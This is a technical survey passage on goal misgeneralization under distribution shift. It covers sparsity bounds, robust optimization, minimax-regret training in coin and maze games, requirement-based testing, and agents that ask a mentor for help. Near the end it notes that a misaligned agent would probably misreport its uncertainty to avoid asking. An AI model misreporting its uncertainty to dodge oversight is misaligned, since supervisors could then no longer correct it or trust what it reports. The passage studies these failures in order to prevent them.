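Aaronson and colleagues prove a theorem that does treat the intended rule and the proxy rule differently. It concerns inputs made up of p separate features, such as the columns of a table. A rule is *k-sparse* if its answer depends on at most k of them. Suppose that the true rule f is k-sparse, and let d_k be the VC dimension of the available rules on any fixed choice of k features. If the number of training cases satisfies

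n ≥ C · [(d_k + k · ln p) / ε] · ln(1/(δε)),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every available k-sparse rule h that fits all the training cases has R_D′(h) ≤ ε. This holds for every D′ that gives the same joint distribution as D to the features used by h or by f. All the other features can change in any way at all.

To see why, let A be the set of features that h or f uses. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A. If those features have the same joint distribution in training and deployment, disagreement is equally likely in both, so R_D′(h) = R_D(h). The classic VC theorem then bounds R_D(h). d_k includes the term k · ln p because we don't know in advance which features matter, but this term is small. With k = 10, it is about 138 for a million features and about 145 for two million.

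The theorem works well for the cat-or-dog photographs. A classifier that uses only the animal's shape keeps its guarantee when the top-left pixel changes color, because the pixel isn't in A. The XOR rule loses the guarantee because it uses the pixel. A limit of k = 1 would exclude both the XOR rule and the grue rule, since each depends on two features.

Sparsity doesn't exclude the coin proxy. In the simplified game, "touching the coin" and "at the right-hand end" are single features, so the intended rule and the proxy rule are equally sparse. The matching condition separates them. If the classifier uses only the coin, A contains only that feature, which is true of half the stills in both distributions, so the guarantee carries over. If the classifier uses only position, A contains both position and the coin, because the theorem also counts the features of the true rule. These two features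 always coincide in training but usually differ in deployment, so their joint distribution changes and the guarantee no longer applies.

Checking the features one at a time would miss this, because each feature is equally common in training and deployment and only the combination is new. Relaxing the exact match doesn't help much either. A more general version requires the weight ratio to be large enough only for the features in A, but stills on which the two features differ never occur in training, so the ratio is zero for any threshold up to 0.9.

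To apply the theorem, a developer has to know which features the model uses and which ones determine the right answer. In a linear classifier, the nonzero weights show which features the model uses. A neural network mixes its inputs in the first layer and may depend slightly on all of them. If it does, the theorem requires the training and deployment distributions to match over the whole input. Raw pixels pose a similar problem. When the task is to find a coin that can appear almost anywhere on the screen, nearly every pixel is relevant.

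Aaronson and colleagues partly address the mixing with a version of the theorem for rules that depend on only a few weighted sums of the input features. The training and deployment distributions then have to match only on those sums. But "contains a coin" isn't a weighted sum of pixels, so a developer would still need a reliable way to identify the concepts a network has learned. The theorem turns a question about behavior in unseen situations into one about what the model computes. Researchers can at least investigate that question before deployment, although they can't answer it with a held-out score.

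Their census experiment, in which a classifier that used nearly all of the 711 columns transferred poorly from California to Texas, is consistent with the theorem. Only 287 of those columns came from the standard features for predicting income. These are the balanced accuracies at several levels of sparsity:

| Columns used (average) | Held-out Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
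| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Very sparse classifiers do worse in both states, so using fewer columns is not always better. Performance in Texas falls by 1.4 percentage points between 102 and 604 columns, and by another 8.1 between 604 and 702. Over that last stretch, Aaronson and colleagues also made the penalty on weights a thousand times weaker, which lets the weights grow, so the number of columns may not be the only cause. They also filled columns for categories found only in California with zeros for Texas. They claim only an association between sparsity and transfer. They measured how much individual features shifted, not the joint distribution in the theorem, and nobody knows which features determine income.

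### Several training environments

Developers who can't say which features matter might look for ones that behave the same way in several training environments, such as different hospitals. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) works out what this requires. A feature's *variation* is the largest difference between its distributions in any two environments, comparing only cases with the same label. Its *informativeness* measures how well it separates the labels.

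The crucial assumption is that an informative feature with variation v across the training environments has variation at most s(v) across all environments, including unseen ones. The function s, called the *expansion function*, must approach zero as v does, so a feature that is perfectly stable in training has to remain stable everywhere. For classifiers with a linear final layer, the worst loss in any environment exceeds the worst training loss by at most a constant times s(v), where v here is the largest variation of any combination of the model's features. A lower bound of the same form shows that the dependence on s is unavoidable in some problems.

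Suppose the coin classifier is trained on desert levels and forest levels, and the coin is always at the right-hand end. Whenever the agent is touching the coin, the agent is at the end, so position has zero variation and is perfectly informative. In deployment, the agent is at the end in only 10 percent of the stills in which it touches the coin, so the variation rises to 0.9. An expansion function can't map zero variation to a positive value, so the problem counts as unlearnable. Ye and colleagues give a similar example with digits on colored backgrounds, where the training data don't determine whether the task is to recognize digits or colors.

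A third environment could change this if it placed the coin elsewhere in a tenth of its successful stills. Position would then have a variation of 0.1 in training, while the coin feature would still have none. An expansion function with s(0.1) = 0.9 would be possible, and a method that looks for stable features could favor the coin because it varies less. Adding snow levels with the coin still at the end would not help, because the environments have to differ in the respect that separates the goals.

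Developers can measure variation across the environments they have, and Ye and colleagues improved model selection by favoring accurate models with low variation. But developers can't check s before deployment, because it describes environments that nobody has sampled.

Some theorems instead assume that the deployment environment comes from the same population as the training environments. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) uses this assumption to bound the loss in a new environment, and *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the number of environments needed. These are in-distribution guarantees that treat each environment as a single "case". They help if displaced coins are a normal part of that population, but not if displaced coins first appear after training.

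Without an assumption linking training to deployment, the bound keeps a term for the remaining difference between them. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) derives a bound in which one term depends on the distance between the training and deployment environments. The other terms shrink as the number of environments and the number of cases in each one grow. Zheng concedes that nothing can be done about the distance term during training, when the deployment distribution is unknown.

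### Every distribution within a set distance

*Distributionally robust optimization* trains a model to minimize its worst expected loss over all distributions within a chosen distance of D. If D′ lies within that distance, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the expected loss in deployment. Which distributions are included depends on how distance is measured. Under KL(D′‖D), every distribution at a finite distance gives zero probability to anything that D never produces. So if the coin is never displaced in training, no finite radius includes a deployment distribution in which it is.

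The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. It is the smallest average distance that cases must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For ordinary training, *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives an upper bound with three parts. The first is the Wasserstein distance multiplied by L, the most that the loss can change per unit of movement. The second is the gap between the lowest losses attainable in training and in deployment, and the third is a sampling error that shrinks as the data grow. The second part also appears in the bounds for robust methods.

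Suppose a level is a line from 0 to 1 and the loss is the distance between the coin and the place where the agent stops. The coin is always at 1 in training, but in deployment it is equally likely to be anywhere on the line. It moves by 0.5 on average, so the Wasserstein distance between training and deployment is 0.5. An agent that always goes to the end has a loss of zero in training and 0.5 in deployment, while an agent that goes to the coin has zero loss in both. Ordinary training doesn't favor either agent, because both have zero training loss. Robust training with a radius of 0.5 favors the agent that goes to the coin, because its worst-case loss is zero and the other agent's is 0.5.

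Robust training can therefore reject a proxy that the training distribution never exposed, but it needs a correct loss for levels that never occurred in training. The designers of a game can supply one because the reward function already specifies the coin as the goal. When correct answers come from human labels, the training data contain none for the missing cases. Some robustness methods alter an input and keep its old label. Such a method could alter a still by moving the coin away from an agent at the right-hand end while keeping the label "yes", which would teach the classifier the proxy.

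The other requirement is that D′ lies within the radius. A developer has to choose the radius before deployment, and testing that choice requires inputs that resemble those in deployment. A larger radius is safer but means training the model for many shifts that will never happen.

### What training data cannot forecast

Several results from 2026 show that some of the error under shift comes from missing information, whatever the training method. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, studies a world that alternates between calm and crisis. If crises make up a share π of training and p of deployment, the exact change in a model's expected loss is

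R_D′(h) − R_D(h) = (p − π) · (loss in a crisis − loss in calm).

The same formula applies to distinguishing situations, with α and β in place of π and p.

If training contains no crises, no learner can avoid some minimum extra loss, and more data from calm periods doesn't reduce it. This follows from another argument that compares two worlds with identical training data. The minimum is proportional to p times the HΔH discrepancy between calm and crisis.

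Poudel tested the theory on 25 years of global stock indices. The predicted penalty tracked the real loss of performance, with a rank correlation of 0.73, when the calculation used the share of crises that actually followed, but an estimate from the training data alone showed no significant correlation. The data showed what crises look like but not when the next one would come. Similarly, a developer might know exactly which situations separate two goals without knowing how common those situations will be in use.

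Elaborate training methods may not do much better than simple ones. *Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2026) finds that, under some conditions, minimizing the average loss over the training environments is nearly optimal. This could explain why algorithms built for distribution shift have failed to beat ordinary training on DomainBed, a standard collection of tests.

Labeled deployment cases supply the missing information directly. Zhu and colleagues extend their guarantee to a new distribution of prompts by scoring the finished model on a sample from it, which requires an automatic checker that still works on the new prompts. This is a held-out test on D′, and its margin shrinks as the sample grows. Ben-David and colleagues also analyze adding deployment cases to the training data. If these cases have weight w in the training loss, the penalty for the shift falls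 to (1 − w) · (½ d_HΔH + λ). In the coin example, w = 0.9 reduces the penalty from 0.9 to 0.09, although a small deployment sample makes the weighted loss noisier.

Even a few such cases can distinguish two goals that often call for different answers. The proxy rule agrees with the correct label on only one in ten deployment stills, so the probability that it gets five in a row right is 0.00001.

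## Guarantees that cover many situations or requirements

A developer without labeled deployment cases can still change what the guarantee covers. Researchers have tried alternatives to bounding an average over D: bounding the worst case over a whole space of levels, testing a model against many separate requirements, and letting an agent ask for help when it encounters something new.

### The worst level instead of the average one

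Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose Theorem 1 allows a near-perfect average score with the wrong goal, propose a different training objective, *minimax expected regret*. Let G(π; θ) be the regret of policy π in level θ, its shortfall from the best return attainable there. Training looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible:

minimize over π the value of max_θ G(π; θ).

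This amounts to a game between the policy and an adversary, a program that picks the levels where the current policy falls furthest short. The policy trains on those levels, and then the adversary picks again. For example, if the mouse runs to the corner wherever the cheese is, the adversary picks levels where the cheese is somewhere else.

If training gets within ε of the smallest possible maximum regret, then by Theorem 2 the policy's expected return is within ε of the best attainable under every deployment distribution D′ over levels in the space. A policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy plays every level optimally and has zero regret in each. The smallest possible maximum regret is therefore zero, and the trained policy has regret of at most ε in every level. Its expected regret under D′ is a weighted average of these regrets, so it is also at most ε.

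Neither α nor β appears in this bound. A policy that meets the minimax criterion with ε = 0.001 loses at most 0.001 in deployment, whereas the earlier example allowed a loss of more than 0.72. If the adversary finds only levels whose regret is within η of the worst, the bound becomes ε + η. Conversely, any policy within ε of optimal under *every* distribution over the levels meets the minimax criterion with the same ε.

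The guarantee weakens when the policy can't see the whole level. Suppose that in two of the levels the cheese is behind one of two closed doors, and the mouse can open only one. Choosing at random gives an expected regret of 1/2 in both levels, and no policy has a better worst case. The criterion then allows a regret of 1/2 in every level, even those with the cheese in plain view, so the bound for a deployment made up of those easy levels is ε + 1/2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refined version of the criterion that could fix this.

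The adversary maximizes regret instead of minimizing return because an adversary that looks for low returns will choose levels in which no policy can score. When the researchers tried minimizing return in the corner game, the cheese was out of reach in about 80 percent of the levels the adversary collected, compared with 18 percent of ordinary levels. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. A level with unreachable cheese has zero regret, so an adversary that maximizes regret does not choose it.

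### How adversarial training did

An exact search over every level is infeasible, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximate methods in their three maze games. The first, prioritized level replay, samples levels from the training mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimated regret for further training. The second, ACCEL, also makes random edits to the levels it has kept, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could produce variants of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

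Standard training in the corner game needed displaced cheese in about 10 percent of levels to generalize correctly. All the adversarial methods did so with 1 percent, and some with less. The best combination, ACCEL given the exact attainable return, generalized correctly in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. The adversarial runs took about twice as long as standard ones in the two cheese games.

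When training contained no levels that distinguish the goals, replay could not find any. But a version of ACCEL whose edits could put the cheese anywhere still prevented the failure. Prevention depended on whether the adversary could generate distinguishing levels, not on whether D already contained them.

The methods did less well when they had to estimate regret, because that requires an estimate of the best attainable return. The exact calculation for Keys and Chests compares 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests. Few real tasks allow such a calculation, so the researchers also tried a general-purpose estimate, the highest return the agent had achieved in a given level.

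In Keys and Chests this estimate failed badly. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely earns a high return there by chance. Suppose it could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one, and now opens one every time. Its estimated regret is zero, although it is missing two chests, so the adversary doesn't select the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than standard training. It also did worse than simple replay, apparently because it could edit levels more freely, so the bad estimates had more effect on which levels it produced.

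Even the agents that did well failed at some cheese positions when the researchers tested them on 122 levels that differed only in where the cheese was. Theorem 2 applies only to a policy whose worst regret is nearly as low as possible, and these experiments don't establish that for any agent. To certify an agent with the theorem, a developer would need a bound on its regret in the worst level, which a random held-out test doesn't provide.

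A great advantage of this approach is that nobody has to know the proxy goal beforehand. However, it assumes that developers can generate levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and that the reward is correct in those levels. If the space contains only levels with the coin at the right-hand end, the intended policy and the proxy policy both have zero regret in every level, so both satisfy the criterion equally well. The reward for touching the coin is correct wherever the coin is, but human feedback on unusual cases may be wrong.

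### Many requirements instead of one score

Designers can seldom write down a single loss function for everything they want, but they can often list many specific requirements. In October 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proposed *Aligned-PAC learning*, which uses such a list. Each requirement t consists of a loss function ℓ_t, a distribution of cases D_t and a threshold τ_t for the acceptable expected loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how far the car departs from human driving on ordinary roads. Another might limit the rate of collisions over a distribution consisting only of hazards.

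Let 𝒯 be a distribution over requirements, and let r_t(h) be the expected loss of model h on requirement t. The aim is to minimize the probability that h violates a requirement drawn from 𝒯:

P( r_t(h) > τ_t ), for t drawn from 𝒯.

Once the car meets the requirement for ordinary roads, it gets no extra credit for imitating people more closely, so closer imitation can't compensate for hitting obstacles. Separate requirements also prevent an average from hiding failures in rare situations, because a rare hazard gets its own test, in which every case includes that hazard.

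Developers can hold out whole requirements as well as individual cases, training the model on some requirements drawn from 𝒯 and testing it on others. For each requirement, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua square the amount by which the expected loss exceeds the threshold, or assign a score of zero if the model meets the requirement. The *misalignment gap* is the average score over 𝒯 minus the average over the training requirements. A large gap means that performance on the training requirements overstates performance across 𝒯.

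The simplest test draws N fresh requirements and k fresh cases from each. It then makes N random picks from the training requirements, again with k fresh cases each, and subtracts one average score from the other. If losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, and

N = 8 · ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up,

the estimate is within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln(80) is about 4.382, so N is 3,506 and k is 10. The fresh requirements use 35,060 cases and re-testing the training requirements uses as many again, for a total of 70,120.

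The estimate of each average has two sources of error. Randomly sampling the requirements contributes at most ε/4, by Hoeffding's inequality. Testing only k cases per requirement contributes at most 1/(4k), which is 0.025 here, because squaring turns random noise into apparent violations. Suppose a model's loss on a requirement is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the threshold is 1/2. The model meets the requirement exactly, but a test with ten cases gives an average score of 0.0125 instead of zero. Testing more requirements doesn't remove this bias. The two errors add up to at most 0.05 for each average, and so to at most 0.1 for the gap.

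An accuracy of 0.1 is coarse. Even if the model meets all its training requirements and the estimated gap is zero, the average score over 𝒯 could be 0.1, and the model could be failing one requirement in ten as badly as possible.

### The price of greater accuracy

The number of cases in the simple test grows as 1/ε³. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reduce this to 1/ε² with a *multilevel estimator*, which tests most requirements on only a few cases. It first computes a rough score from one case for each of many requirements. It then estimates how much the average score would change with two cases per requirement instead of one, with four instead of two, and so on. Each correction compares the score from all of a requirement's cases with the average of the scores from the two halves. Most of the random error cancels in this comparison, and more cancels as the number of cases grows, so the corrections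 that use many cases per requirement need few requirements.

With ε = 0.1, one run of the multilevel method uses 21,851 requirements with one case each at the first stage and 121 requirements with 32 cases each at the last. But reaching 95 percent confidence takes 31 runs for each of the two averages, or about 4.05 million cases, compared with 70,120 for the simple test. With the constants in the published proof, the multilevel method needs fewer cases than the simple test only when ε is below roughly 0.0015. No method can improve on the 1/ε² growth in the worst case, and the number of fresh requirements has to grow just as fast. For ε = 0.01, the simple test needs about 350,000 fresh requirements.

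Ruling out frequent and substantial violations takes much less testing. Suppose a developer accepts a model only if it passes 60 fresh requirements with 35 cases each, or 2,100 cases in total. A model whose loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than a tenth of the requirements in 𝒯 has at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all. However, an acceptable model may fail by chance if its loss is close to some of the thresholds. In all these tests, the developer must settle on the model before drawing the requirements, and must draw new requirements after using the results to change it.

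Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a form of boosting that makes a system meet all n training requirements. They assume that some model meets almost every requirement in 𝒯 with a margin γ to spare, and that for any weighting of the training requirements, ordinary training gets within some ξ < γ of the lowest possible weighted loss. The method starts with equal weights, trains a model, and tests it on a fresh case from each requirement. It then raises the weights of the requirements on which the model did badly relative to the threshold, lowers the others, and trains another model. After B rounds, the finished system picks one of the B models at random each time someone uses it.

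If B is at least 32 · ln((n + 1)/δ) / ρ², where ρ = γ − ξ, then with probability at least 1 − δ this system meets every training requirement with at least ρ/4 to spare. For 100 requirements, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that means 24,355 rounds of training, which is impractical for a large model unless the constants are very pessimistic. The guarantee also applies to the average over the random choice, so some individual models may violate some requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many training requirements a learner needs to do well on unseen ones.

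### A requirement that nobody included

Suppose that 𝒯 covers the coin game with requirements for deserts, forests, extra enemies and tight time limits, but the coin is at the right-hand end in all of them. The intended policy and the proxy policy then have the same expected loss on every requirement that 𝒯 can produce, and the same misalignment gap, so drawing more requirements from 𝒯 cannot distinguish them. The original argument applies with requirements in place of cases, because the new guarantee is also an in-distribution guarantee, over 𝒯.

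If one requirement in a thousand does involve displaced coins, a sample of 3,506 has a 97 percent chance of including at least one. A developer who checks each requirement's results separately would probably notice the failure. The average score wouldn't reveal it, because these requirements can add at most 0.001 to the average, which the test measures only to within 0.1.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua state that all their guarantees are relative to the chosen distribution of requirements. They warn that a large collection of near-duplicates may leave important parts of the task unspecified, and they list constructing a faithful distribution as an open problem. One idea is to have an AI agent propose requirements and look for missing ones by studying how candidate models fail, but the agent and the model might share blind spots. The theorems also assume that 𝒯 is fixed, so they would not cover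 an agent that adapts its proposals to the model.

The framework is still useful to designers who suspect a particular problem, though the suspicion has to come from outside the theory. For example, a designer who wonders whether the agent cares about the coin can add "collect the coin wherever it is" as a requirement, without knowing how often coins will move in deployment.

### Asking a mentor

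Some situations will be missing from both the generated levels and the list of requirements. Plaut considers distribution shift unavoidable in general settings and wants agents to recognize unfamiliar situations and ask for help. A supervisor, whom he calls a mentor, can then supply the information that the training data lack.

The main theorem, by Plaut and colleagues, concerns an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment and acts for T steps without being reset. Its mistakes may be permanent. At each step it can ask the mentor, who demonstrates what they would do. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state. Under the theorem's assumptions, some algorithm keeps both the regret and the number of queries growing more slowly than T, so the average regret per step and the share of steps with a query both approach zero as T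 grows. Earlier results of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one.

The crucial assumption is *local generalization*, which limits how badly the mentor's advice can fail in a similar situation. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. For any two situations s and s′,

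|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖,

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the situations and L is a constant. For example, advice about a 3-millimeter spot on an X-ray should be almost as good for a 3.1-millimeter spot that is otherwise similar.

The algorithm runs an ordinary learner that proposes an action at each step. The agent takes that action only if the mentor has already chosen it in some situation within a distance w of the current one. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does. An unsupervised mistake therefore adds at most L·w to the chance of catastrophe. If L is 1 and w is 0.001, 20 such mistakes add at most 0.02.

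A smaller w makes the agent safer but also makes it ask more often. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on queries has a term proportional to 1/wⁿ. With the w that Plaut and colleagues choose, the total added risk shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), and the number of queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). These rates are slow unless n is very small. Without the constant factors, they give:

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Share of a million steps with a query | Steps before the share falls to 1 percent |
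|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These are upper bounds, and an agent in an orderly environment might ask much less. The theorem is more useful as evidence that safe learning is possible in principle than as a forecast of how much supervision it would need.

The mentor's policy must also belong to a known set of policies simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues proved earlier that without this assumption, any algorithm whose query rate falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. In the proof, the inputs fall into many small sections, each with its own safe action, and the agent learns nothing about one section from advice about another. Suppose there are 100,000 sections and a million steps, L is 1, and the agent has asked about hardly any of the sections. A wrong guess carries an average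 risk of only 2.5 in a million, but the agent guesses wrong about half the time, so it has a 29 percent chance of completing every step safely.

### Whether the agent will know when to ask

Unlike a larger sample from D, a mentor can tell the agent whether to go for the coin or the wall. But the agent has to ask, and the theorem assumes that it can measure exactly how far a new situation is from earlier ones. Plaut calls this assumption unrealistic. Suppose a mentor has advised the agent to keep running right in a level with the coin at the end. If the agent's measure of distance treats a level with the coin halfway along as almost identical, it may not ask again. It would then follow the earlier advice and miss the coin.

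Plaut and others tested this in CoinRun, where the agent could ask a mentor to take control for the rest of an episode. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than these methods were built to detect. Two simple rules did best: asking when the probability of the agent's most likely action fell below a threshold, and asking with a fixed probability at every step.

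The second rule works because an agent that misses the coin stays in the level longer and has more chances to ask for help. This depends on the wrong goal being harmless. If reaching the wall had killed the agent, help would often have come too late. Plaut describes the results as moderate success at best.

He also accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. The method is meant for use during training, not for catching a finished agent that already has the wrong goal. It relies on the agent being designed to be uncertain about its objective, which gives it a reason to seek information. The mentor also has to be good, because the regret bound compares the agent only with the mentor. An agent that learns code review from an engineer who misses subtle flaws can miss them too and still satisfy the bound.

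When no mentor is available, an agent can abstain by doing nothing or switching to a safe fallback. Plaut describes a theorem, proved with Sarah Liaw, for an agent that must choose at each step between acting on its trained policy and abstaining for zero reward. Acting earns a positive reward in the most familiar situation, and the reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. If the reward is 1 in the most familiar situation and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, acting at a distance of 1 loses at most 1. The agent can therefore explore nearby situations with limited losses and abstain in distant ones. Its average regret relative to the best possible choice of when to act approaches zero. The theorem requires that the agent know how unfamiliar each situation is and that situations be drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

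Abstaining has also had some success with language models that use tools. In another experiment that Plaut reports, researchers gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks and added a prompt that listed when they should quit. On scales from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and average helpfulness fell by 0.03. No comparison prompt stressed safety without offering the option to quit, so some of the safety gain may have come from the reminder to be careful.
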